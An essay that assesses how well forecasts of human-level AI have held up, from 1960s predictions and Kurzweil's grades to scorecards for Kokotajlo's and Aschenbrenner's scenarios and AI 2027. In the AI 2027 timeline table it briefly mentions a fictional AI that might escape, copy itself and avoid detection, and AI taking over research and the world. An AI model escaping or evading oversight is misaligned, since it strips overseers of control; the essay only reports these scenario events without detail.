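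The second boom came in the early 1980s, when companies began to buy "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One such system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser argues that this boom was mostly about useful products and had little to do with human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on hardware trends, and two were Moravec's. Researchers were also visibly nervous about repeating their old mistake. They coined "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior figures urged the field not to oversell.

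He admits that the evidence is mixed. Japan, for example, launched a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers" in 1981. The collection is also missing several forecasts that he came across. Still, promises of human-level AI from the 1970s and 1980s are hard to find, despite the claim that experts have made them in every decade since the 1950s.

Some people also doubted the optimists at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. After hearing Minsky's bets on what computers would eventually do at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "Will I live so long?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed attack on the field's methods, which most AI researchers ignored or misrepresented. Muehlhauser expected the attack to be poor but concluded that it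 was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made it one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Muehlhauser counts them among those who credit Dreyfus with being right on many points.

Muehlhauser guesses that with under 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, and that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He made this guess knowing how the predictions had turned out, as he acknowledges, so it is weak evidence about what a careful outsider would have concluded at the time.

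### Ninety-five dated predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people remember the most extreme ones. To get a better sample, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, which two researchers had assembled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction was about an AI somewhat above or below human level, he used its date unchanged. These rules are reasonable but crude. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edition of the same collection, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50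 years apart, although forecasters using these phrases probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that gaps of 50 years between expert predictions were common. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise added nothing. They argued that this was to be expected because people become good judges when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and most AI experts never get any on their predictions of human-level AI.

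The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", meaning roughly that they relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they mistook this label for a record of who was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, so it is not surprising that the groups looked alike.

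Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's actual field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The samples are tiny, with only 13 AGI researchers among the predictions since 2000, but the table fits the explanation that people who think AGI is close are more likely to devote their careers to it. Publicity probably adds to the effect, since people may be keener to announce exciting dates. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements did. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser noted that about 70% of the 65 predictions left in the later edition came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one man's series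 of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar numbers of years until AI, except for six made before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole collection, and this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* concludes that past forecasts were not unreasonably optimistic in general, apart from a handful of very early ones. That seems too generous, because if people in 1995 and 2010 gave the same number of years, the expected wait had not shortened after 15 years of progress. However, most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so views had little time to change.

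According to a more cynical theory, forecasters predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She had reportedly plotted predictions of when people could copy their minds into computers, and found that each forecaster's date matched their own seventieth birthday. Kelly said nobody had kept the data.

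Predictions of human-level AI do not fit the Maes-Garreau law. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait. The page adds that the law could still hold for mind copying, which would save a person from death much more directly. Wishful thinking may still have affected the early forecasts in other ways.

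### Why Kurzweil's hit rate depends on who counts

Kurzweil is the only early forecaster who made enough near-term predictions to have something like a track record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces his count of 108 predictions, of which he judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 more essentially correct, or 94% in total. His admirers more often quote 86%, which Luu's *Futurist predictions* traces to a larger set of 147. Of these, 115 counted as correct, and the figure reaches 86% only if 12 near misses are added.

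For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online, nine of whom completed some of the grading. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all leave the same ones ungraded. They judged about as many statements right as wrong. Armstrong considered this pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead, which seems fair given how specific many of them were.

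The first reason for the gap between 94% and about half is that Kurzweil and Armstrong counted predictions differently. Kurzweil found 108 and Armstrong found 172. Suppose a sentence predicts that most people will carry a portable computer and will mainly talk to it, and only the first part comes true. Three graders could describe this result accurately and still score it differently. A lenient grader may count one prediction that was essentially correct. A grader who splits the sentence will count one hit and one miss, and a strict grader who requires the whole sentence to be true will count one miss.

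Vague wording widens the gap between Kurzweil's own score and the volunteers' score. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* asked whether a sentence of the form "X is Y" means that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil could easily count a prediction as correct if the product was on sale somewhere, while a volunteer might look for it in ordinary homes. Another commenter argued in his defence that graders who misunderstand a prediction are marking a more or less random claim, and most random claims about the future are false. Some of the misses may therefore be the graders' errors. Even so, the independent figure deserves more trust, because a forecaster who marks his own work has an interest in the result.

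The results were much worse at a longer range. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 and found more than half of them strongly wrong. They judged whether each statement was true in 2019, so a development that came two years later counted as a miss. This is a fair way to test Kurzweil's dates, but it is harsh as a test of whether he got the general direction right. His main remaining forecast, made 30 years ahead, is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Whether the forecast is graded as correct will depend a good deal on how long and how expert the questioning has to be.

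### Should early mistakes lower trust in a forecaster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the argument that AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 he thought this almost certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time, because his earlier forecasts had been dramatic, confident and wrong.

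Two of the predictions Garfinkel cited had clearly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cited a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined progress coming from a few programmers in a basement who would hit on a deep insight and need very little computing power. Progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had said were important. But Garfinkel added that Hanson had praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

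Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that he was barely an adult in 1999 and had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. They also pointed out that the 2001 text called its date "only a guess" that depended on funding. Disowning the early work helps his case somewhat, since a forecaster who learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. But the forecasts are still part of his record, and Garfinkel could not find a place where Yudkowsky had drawn lessons from these misses for his later AI forecasts.

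A better objection is that Garfinkel cherry-picked his cases. He said so openly, and added that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. One AI safety researcher replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that more cautious people avoid such criticism mostly by never making big claims. On this view, readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's.

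Another commenter answered that the exact probabilities matter when people have to spend money. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of cases. Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker and questions only his probabilities.

Garfinkel's evidence is relevant to those probabilities but limited. Two failed predictions, picked because they failed and stated without clear odds, cannot establish how well calibrated a forecaster is, though they do make it reasonable to discount the forecaster's confidence about dates. They have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, or on the timelines of people who reached similar dates by other methods.

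### What the failures imply for current forecasts

The number of failed early predictions is weaker evidence against present short timelines than it seems, although many people expect these timelines to fail because earlier ones did. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be a failure, whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, 15 of the 95 predictions they studied had failed, and none could have succeeded because AGI had not arrived. The 15 were not independent tests either, because several came from the same few people with the same ideas about how machines would think.

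A better base rate counts years of effort. Suppose somebody knows only that researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded in 70 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, begins by treating every possible yearly success rate as equally likely. After n years of failure, it gives this chance of success within the next m years:

chance = m / (n + m + 1)

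For the ten years from 2026 this comes to 10/81, or about 12%. The estimate is rough. In 1966 the same formula would have given 48% for the following decade, so its starting assumption is clearly generous. It also ignores that researchers now have far more money and computing power than in 1966. Still, it suggests that the long wait justifies demanding strong evidence from anyone who is confident of AGI by 2030, but not putting the chance near zero.

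The early failures count more heavily against current forecasts if today's forecasters are repeating the old mistakes. The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s rested on very little evidence. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match people in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Nobody had measured how AI performance grew with computing power, and the programs of the time worked only on small, simplified problems and mostly failed when researchers tried them on bigger ones. Current systems have so far improved as developers enlarged them, and forecasters can measure the improvement. Dreyfus's criticisms also do not automatically apply to current systems, because he aimed them at programs with hand-written rules.

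Moravec's failure is more relevant, since *Bio Anchors* and similar models also start from the computing power of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala objected to this kind of argument before anyone knew how it would turn out. They distinguished "grind", or progress from steady work and money, from insight, whose timing nobody can predict. Forecasters can use a hardware trend to predict the date of AGI only if grind is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often didn't show that it was. People who expect AGI soon can now cite evidence that Moravec lacked, since larger training runs have repeatedly produced new abilities. Their critics reply that some missing ability, such as continual learning, may still need an insight.

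Muehlhauser quotes a warning in a 1982 *Fortune* article about the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that more progress of the same kind will lead to real intelligence. Researchers had made this mistake with chess, and a forecaster who takes high marks in exams or coding tests to mean that AI is most of the way to AGI may be repeating it. Forecasters can guard against it by asking what current methods cannot do and why, an approach that served Shannon and Dreyfus well. The hardware-based forecasts can soon be partly tested, since Legg's median is 2028, Kurzweil's deadline is 2029 and Vinge's range ends in 2030.

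## Scenarios checked claim by claim

Kurzweil, Legg and Vinge named dates that are still a few years away. Two newer forecasts are easier to check because they describe the years before AGI in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo published the first in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the second in June 2024. Several people have since scored them claim by claim. Both forecasts did well on technology and worse on politics, although the percentages make the scoring look much more precise than it is.

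### A history of 2022 to 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) describes an imagined future from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, assuming that everything he had written about the earlier years was true. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most people who write such stories do. He had to invent a great deal, and he sometimes kept a step that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He fully expected real events to diverge from the story quickly.

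| Year | What Kokotajlo described |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Models far better than GPT-3 power chatbots that are fun but erratic, and intellectuals call them shallow |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, revenue covers the cost within about a year, and the hype is "insane" |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models and train nothing much bigger; hype fades; the chip shortage eases; the US and China fight over chips with export controls; AI propaganda spreads |
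| 2025 | AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation; developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work; hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots; chips run short again; world economic growth has not sped up; the internet splits into political territories |

The story stops there because Kokotajlo never finished the next chapter. He later commented that his median in 2021 had been about 2029, and that AI took over the world in his draft for 2027. He suspected that many readers with timelines of 20 years or more had found the published part reasonable without noticing where it led. People have therefore graded the milder part of his forecast.

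He also challenged anyone who wanted to hold the errors against him to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable way to test whether he did better than his rivals, but a critic can show that a claim was false without a rival scenario. Hardly anyone else had written one, so the comparison with rivals remains mostly untested.

### Thirty-five claims, graded in an hour

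In February 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong, posting as Jonny, graded the scenario's chapters for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025). He listed anything he could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction, including some as loose as "the hype is building". Each one got 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The grading took about an hour. He relied mostly on intuition, with a quick web search where he was especially unsure, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not check them all.

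| Jonny's grade | Claims for 2022 | Claims for 2023 | Claims for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Jonny counted 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong claims, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. They also give an average score of 1.34, while he reported 1.43. These errors are small, and a little over half of the claims were fully correct by either count. The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each chapter builds on the one before.

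Jonny also rated how hard each prediction had been, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for something prescient, with no trend to go on. Every claim he marked as clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's failures came when he was speculating. The two that seemed furthest off to Jonny were that hype would fade in 2024 as the chatbot market filled up, and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Jonny generally found the technical claims more accurate than those about society. He thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

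Jonny then tried to automate the extraction of predictions with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. It returned 29 predictions, of which he accepted 23. He had missed two of these himself, which probably explains how his own list grew from 33 to 35. The model also merged separate predictions, skipped whole passages, and invented a date of 2030 for a claim about Taiwan in the 2024 chapter.

The model's grades were poor, differing from Jonny's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. He tested only the claims for 2022 and 2023, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2023 and it could not search the web. Marking every claim for those two years as correct would have matched his grades more closely, with an average difference of about 0.47.

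### Kokotajlo marks his own essay

In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's essay, "He got it all right," and then listed the exceptions. Alexander was helping Kokotajlo write and publicise his next scenario, so he was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo judged himself more harshly in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with the magazine Asterisk.

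Kokotajlo was most successful at predicting the order in which the technology developed. He had asked what each existing ability would make possible next. Developers could train a text-predicting model to hold a conversation, which would give them chatbots. A chatbot could write notes to itself while working through a problem, which is now called chain-of-thought reasoning. Several models could then divide up a task and check one another's work. Kokotajlo called such groups "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble the software that now runs AI agents. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years, though not all of them were exact. In his chapter for 2024, the notes to self work much less well than people had hoped, but OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, that year.

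Two other events happened earlier than in Kokotajlo's scenario. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while he had put the chip battle in 2024. The AI program Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022 rather than 2025, though he thinks it was "kind of cheating" because it matched people only when they did not know they were playing a machine.

The clearest failed prediction was about propaganda. Kokotajlo expected political campaigns, governments and technology companies to use AI to shift opinion on a huge scale. He predicted that by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia would each have their own part of the internet, with separate AI systems for censorship and persuasion. Collier replied that people had not sorted themselves in this way, and that AI had changed public debate far less than many had feared in 2021. Kokotajlo agreed that he was "probably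 just wrong", but added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That could be true, but the prediction can't be counted as correct when nobody has measured the effect.

He was also wrong about chip factories. In his story, the industry has built enough by 2024 to end the shortage. Jonny counted seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024, of which only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none the most advanced kind. Collier suggested that people who expect AI soon tend to underestimate how long physical construction takes. Kokotajlo answered that factories were one case, that he had correctly expected self-driving cars to be slow, and that he had underestimated how quickly people would take up AI. He had written that hundreds of millions would talk to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. This is a good answer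 to the charge that he generally exaggerates how fast AI spreads, but it does not really address Collier's point, because people can take up a chatbot by downloading an app, which requires no construction.

Kokotajlo's account of how agents would arrive was half right. He expected developers to combine language models with the trial-and-error training that had produced game-playing programs. They did, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead of the Diplomacy and video games he had imagined. He also expected assistants that would play video games with their users, but he had not worked out how much it would cost to process the images or how little extra revenue a company would earn from it.

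Graders can disagree even about concrete claims, such as how big models will be. Jonny listed the prediction that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive in the essay. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that it was a partial miss, because companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo accepted this.

When Collier asked how much this record should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The later scenario covers fewer years, which should make it easier to get right, but he thinks it contains more technological changes, including AI that learns continually, entirely new designs, and a runaway acceleration of AI research. His answer seems about right. The 2021 essay is good evidence that he could predict how language models would develop, but much weaker evidence about what happens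 when AI takes over AI research, because nothing in the graded chapters depended on that.

### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) relied less on story and more on arithmetic, measuring progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. He expected training computation to grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, and better algorithms to add another half. "Unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent, would add more. By 2027, these gains would together produce a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He therefore called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", where AGI meant a model that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational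 Awareness"* (2024) noted at the time, so he had a financial stake in the forecast.

In *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (2025), Nathan Delisle of the University of Chicago worked out where each trend line should have been by mid-2025 and compared those values with public data.

| Measure | Aschenbrenner's pace | What Delisle found |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment in AI | About $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four large companies, not all of it for AI |
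| AI chips shipped in the year | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| Chips in the largest training cluster | About 300,000 | 100,000–150,000 |
| AI's share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3–2.9%, counting power not yet delivered |
| Yearly revenue from AI at a leading company | $10 billion by early 2025 | $13 billion at Microsoft in January 2025 |

Delisle concluded that Aschenbrenner's estimates "mostly check out". The figures for investment and chips support him, but the electricity figure is too high. It includes 7–9 gigawatts that companies had contracted for or begun to build, and without that capacity, the share falls to about 1%.

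The evidence on algorithms and unhobbling is also thin. Delisle estimated that better algorithms were adding 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and unhobbling 0.2 to 0.9. Aschenbrenner's 0.5 falls near the middle of both ranges. But the range for algorithms runs from a 1.6-fold yearly gain to a 6.3-fold one, so the same evidence would also have fitted a forecast of much slower progress. One reader objected that inventors of new training methods often claim large savings, but few of these methods survive in big training runs.

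Two scorecards followed in 2026, and AI systems did much of the work on both. For *How did Leopold do*, Harris (2026) supplied the prompts and the framing, Anthropic's Claude did the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. Claude found that investment and algorithms were ahead of the pace Aschenbrenner predicted, test results were roughly on pace, and the government response was behind. In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, Edison (2026) disclosed that Claude had helped substantially with the research and writing, and took responsibility for the grades. Newer models that can search the web are probably much better graders than o3-mini. But Anthropic is one of the companies whose progress Claude was judging, and neither author reports a full second grading by people.

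Edison divided the essay into eight predictions and marked three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. AGI by 2027 is one of the open ones. Edison marked the claim that models would outperform college graduates by 2025 or 2026 as on track because of high test scores, but promised to change the grade to wrong if, by the end of 2026, models still could not finish most entry-level office tasks without a person correcting their work.

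The prediction marked wrong was Aschenbrenner's claim that freely downloadable AI models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead. Edison put the best of these models only three to six months behind the leading private ones. A commenter thought the gap was much larger, and argued that investors would not be putting so much money into the leading companies if they had no lasting advantage. Edison conceded that the prediction was not wrong by a huge margin. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, he was right.

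Philipp Dubach reached a similar view in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). He found that most of Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course by May 2026. Aschenbrenner had argued, for example, that models would become far more capable if they could work on a problem for longer, and OpenAI released o1 within months. His political forecasts did worse. He expected the government to draw the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, backed by trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. None of this had happened, and the government had loosened its export controls, though some of the political deadlines have not passed.

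These scorecards agree partly because they share evidence. Edison used both earlier reviews as sources, and relied on Delisle's audit to grade the growth of computing power. Three favourable reviews of that trend would therefore be fewer than three independent checks.

### How the verdict on revenue changed

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from a trend of AI revenue doubling every six months and predicted that it would reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. The graders' verdict on this forecast has changed several times.

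In June 2025 Delisle judged that revenue had passed its first checkpoint but was running several months late. In March 2026 Harris initially called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss", because the best available figure was $60 billion. A commenter pointed out that this was within a factor of two of the forecast and that it was not yet April. About ten minutes later Harris had softened this to say that revenue "isn't quite as high". In June Edison still placed revenue behind the forecast, however it was counted.

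Newer figures make that hard to maintain. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at $65 billion by the end of July. It also cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI market in June. All of these are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year.

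| What has to reach $100 billion by mid-2026 | Latest figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole generative AI market | About $175 billion in June | Met |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | About $105 billion by August | Met, perhaps a month or two late |
| One company | $65 billion at Anthropic by the end of July | Missed by about a third |

The strictest reading is probably closest to what Aschenbrenner meant. According to a reading note on *Situational Awareness*, the claim was that $100 billion was "plausible" for a single big technology company, and Anthropic was not one of the established giants. Anthropic's revenue is also somewhat inflated compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives.

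Even on this reading the error is modest, because revenue that doubles every six months grows from $65 billion to $100 billion in less than four months. Anyone who called the forecast a clear failure in March was judging it before its deadline, and a few months of such rapid growth was enough to change the answer.

### What a hit rate means

Nobody can say whether Kokotajlo's 54% hit rate is good without knowing how hard his claims were to predict. If he had added 20 safe predictions to his essay, such as that people would still use search engines, all 20 would have come true and his hit rate would have risen to 71%, without his having foreseen anything more. Easy predictions help a forecaster less under the Brier and log scores when graders compare forecasters on the same questions, because rivals gain just as much from them. But calculating these scores requires a probability for each claim,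 and Kokotajlo did not give any.

Jonny's difficulty ratings, which he used to pick out the essay's most impressive predictions, are a sensible attempt to fix the problem. But he assigned them in 2025, when he already knew what had happened, and people tend to find events more predictable in hindsight. A better test would have been to ask well-informed people in 2021 how likely each claim was. Some of the essay might have seemed ordinary to the few who already followed language models closely. Dubach raises the same doubt about Aschenbrenner, since anyone who read specialist chip analysts and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of his forecasts. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's real contribution was to combine them into a story with dates.

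Kokotajlo's claims also tend to succeed or fail together, as intermediate predictions generally do. His errors about propaganda, for example, carried over from 2024 into 2026. Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent claims a linked set is worth. With n claims and an average correlation of r between them,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between claims, r, were only 0.2, the 35 claims would carry about as much information as four or five independent ones. This value is only an illustration, because nobody has measured r for this essay. The margin of error on a 54% hit rate would be about 17 percentage points either way with 35 independent claims, but with four or five it would be so wide that the percentage would mean very little.

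The score also depends on which claims the grader chooses, as it did for Kurzweil. In a single sentence about 2023, Kokotajlo predicted the size of the largest models, the cost and duration of their training, and the share of Nvidia's chips it used, which could count as one prediction or four. The propaganda story fills much of his chapters for 2024 and 2026, so a grader who weighted claims by the space he gave them would give him a lower score. The count of 35 also leaves out 2025 and 2026, so it covers neither the arrival of useful agents nor the internet's failure to split.

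Dubach's list shows how generous the selection can be. He counts as a success AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which Aschenbrenner had cited, but AMD has only repeated the forecast, which does not yet show that it is right. He also counts the construction of large AI data centres in the Gulf, which Aschenbrenner had warned against but not exactly predicted. Edison identifies a bias that is harder to avoid, because concrete claims are the easiest to grade and scorecards therefore tend to focus on numbers rather than strategic claims that may matter more.

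### A longer record of one-year predictions

A forecaster who writes checkable predictions every year avoids some of these problems. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the authors grade their own predictions and publish a reason for every verdict. They advise readers to be suspicious of the partial successes.

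| Record | Graded | Hits | Partial | Misses | Full hits | With half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2022–2024 | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% | 67% |
| State of AI Report, predictions from 2018–2025 | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Kokotajlo scores higher, although his longest forecasts looked a little over three years ahead and the State of AI Report's looked only one. The table does not establish that he is the better forecaster, because the questions are quite different. The State of AI Report chooses unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, and notes that it could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Kokotajlo's claim that "the hype is building" would not meet the report's rules, because it has no threshold. Even if the questions had been alike, chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points in full hits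 with samples of this size.

Both records suggest that technology is easier to predict than politics. The State of AI Report had graded 59 predictions by July 2026. With half credit, those about companies and products scored 75%, and those about geopolitics scored 38%. Only four predictions were about geopolitics, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what graders found for Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner.

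The authors say that most of their misses were wrong more about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. This had not happened by 2019, so they marked the prediction as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Kokotajlo predicted the same conflict but placed it in 2024, two years after it began, and Collier gave him credit for foreseeing it.

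## AI 2027 measured by its pace of progress

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group that has tried to measure directly how late the predictions in his second scenario, *AI 2027*, are coming true, which a count of hits and misses cannot show. Its members estimate how fast real events are following the scenario's timeline, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the pace at about 0.65. In November they concluded that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than in the scenario.

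### The story and its authors' own dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, along with research papers on the forecasts behind it. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the end of 2027.

| When | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or add up a budget, but they are unreliable and few people use them; coding agents start to change programmers' work |
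| Late 2025 | OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research and is also a good hacker |
| 2026 | The US defence department contracts with OpenBrain; AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast; the leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself and avoid detection, and OpenBrain keeps it secret |
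| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human coders |
| Rest of 2027 | AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent |

The story then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, they still considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. So if 2027 ends without superintelligence, the story will have been too fast, but they had considered that outcome more likely than not.

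AI 2027 has a year in its title, calls its story a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. It had no note about the authors' medians until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, so readers could reasonably take 2027 as the authors' forecast. But a critic who wants to show that the authors were wrong has to look at the probabilities they gave, and any claim that the story was wrong has to include by how much.

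### How to estimate a pace

The pace-of-progress method starts from a story with numbers and dates in it. The forecasters wait, then check whether events are going in roughly the direction they described. If not, the exercise ends there, because nobody can sensibly say how fast the world is moving towards a future it isn't heading for. If the direction is right, they estimate a speed for each measure:

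pace = time the story took to reach a level / time the world took to reach it

In AI 2027, for example, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, a little under three months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion six months later, in October. Lifland later put progress on this measure at 44% of the scenario's pace, which is about the ratio of the two periods.

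The forecasters then average the measures into one number and use it to stretch or shrink the timeline for the rest of the scenario. Unlike a hit rate, this number can reflect how late a prediction is. On a yearly scorecard, a prediction that comes true three months late and one that never comes true can both count as misses. However, the adjusted timeline depends on which measures go into the average, and on the assumption that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same speed as the part already completed.

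### The grading of February 2026

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) applied the method to everything the story had predicted up to the end of 2025.

| Measure | In the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A curve leading to superhuman coding in March 2027 | Slower than the published curve | 0.66 or 1.04 of the predicted pace |
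| Yearly revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | Well behind |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising towards 1.9 times | About where the story had begun | Behind |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, though perhaps no larger training run | Mostly on pace |

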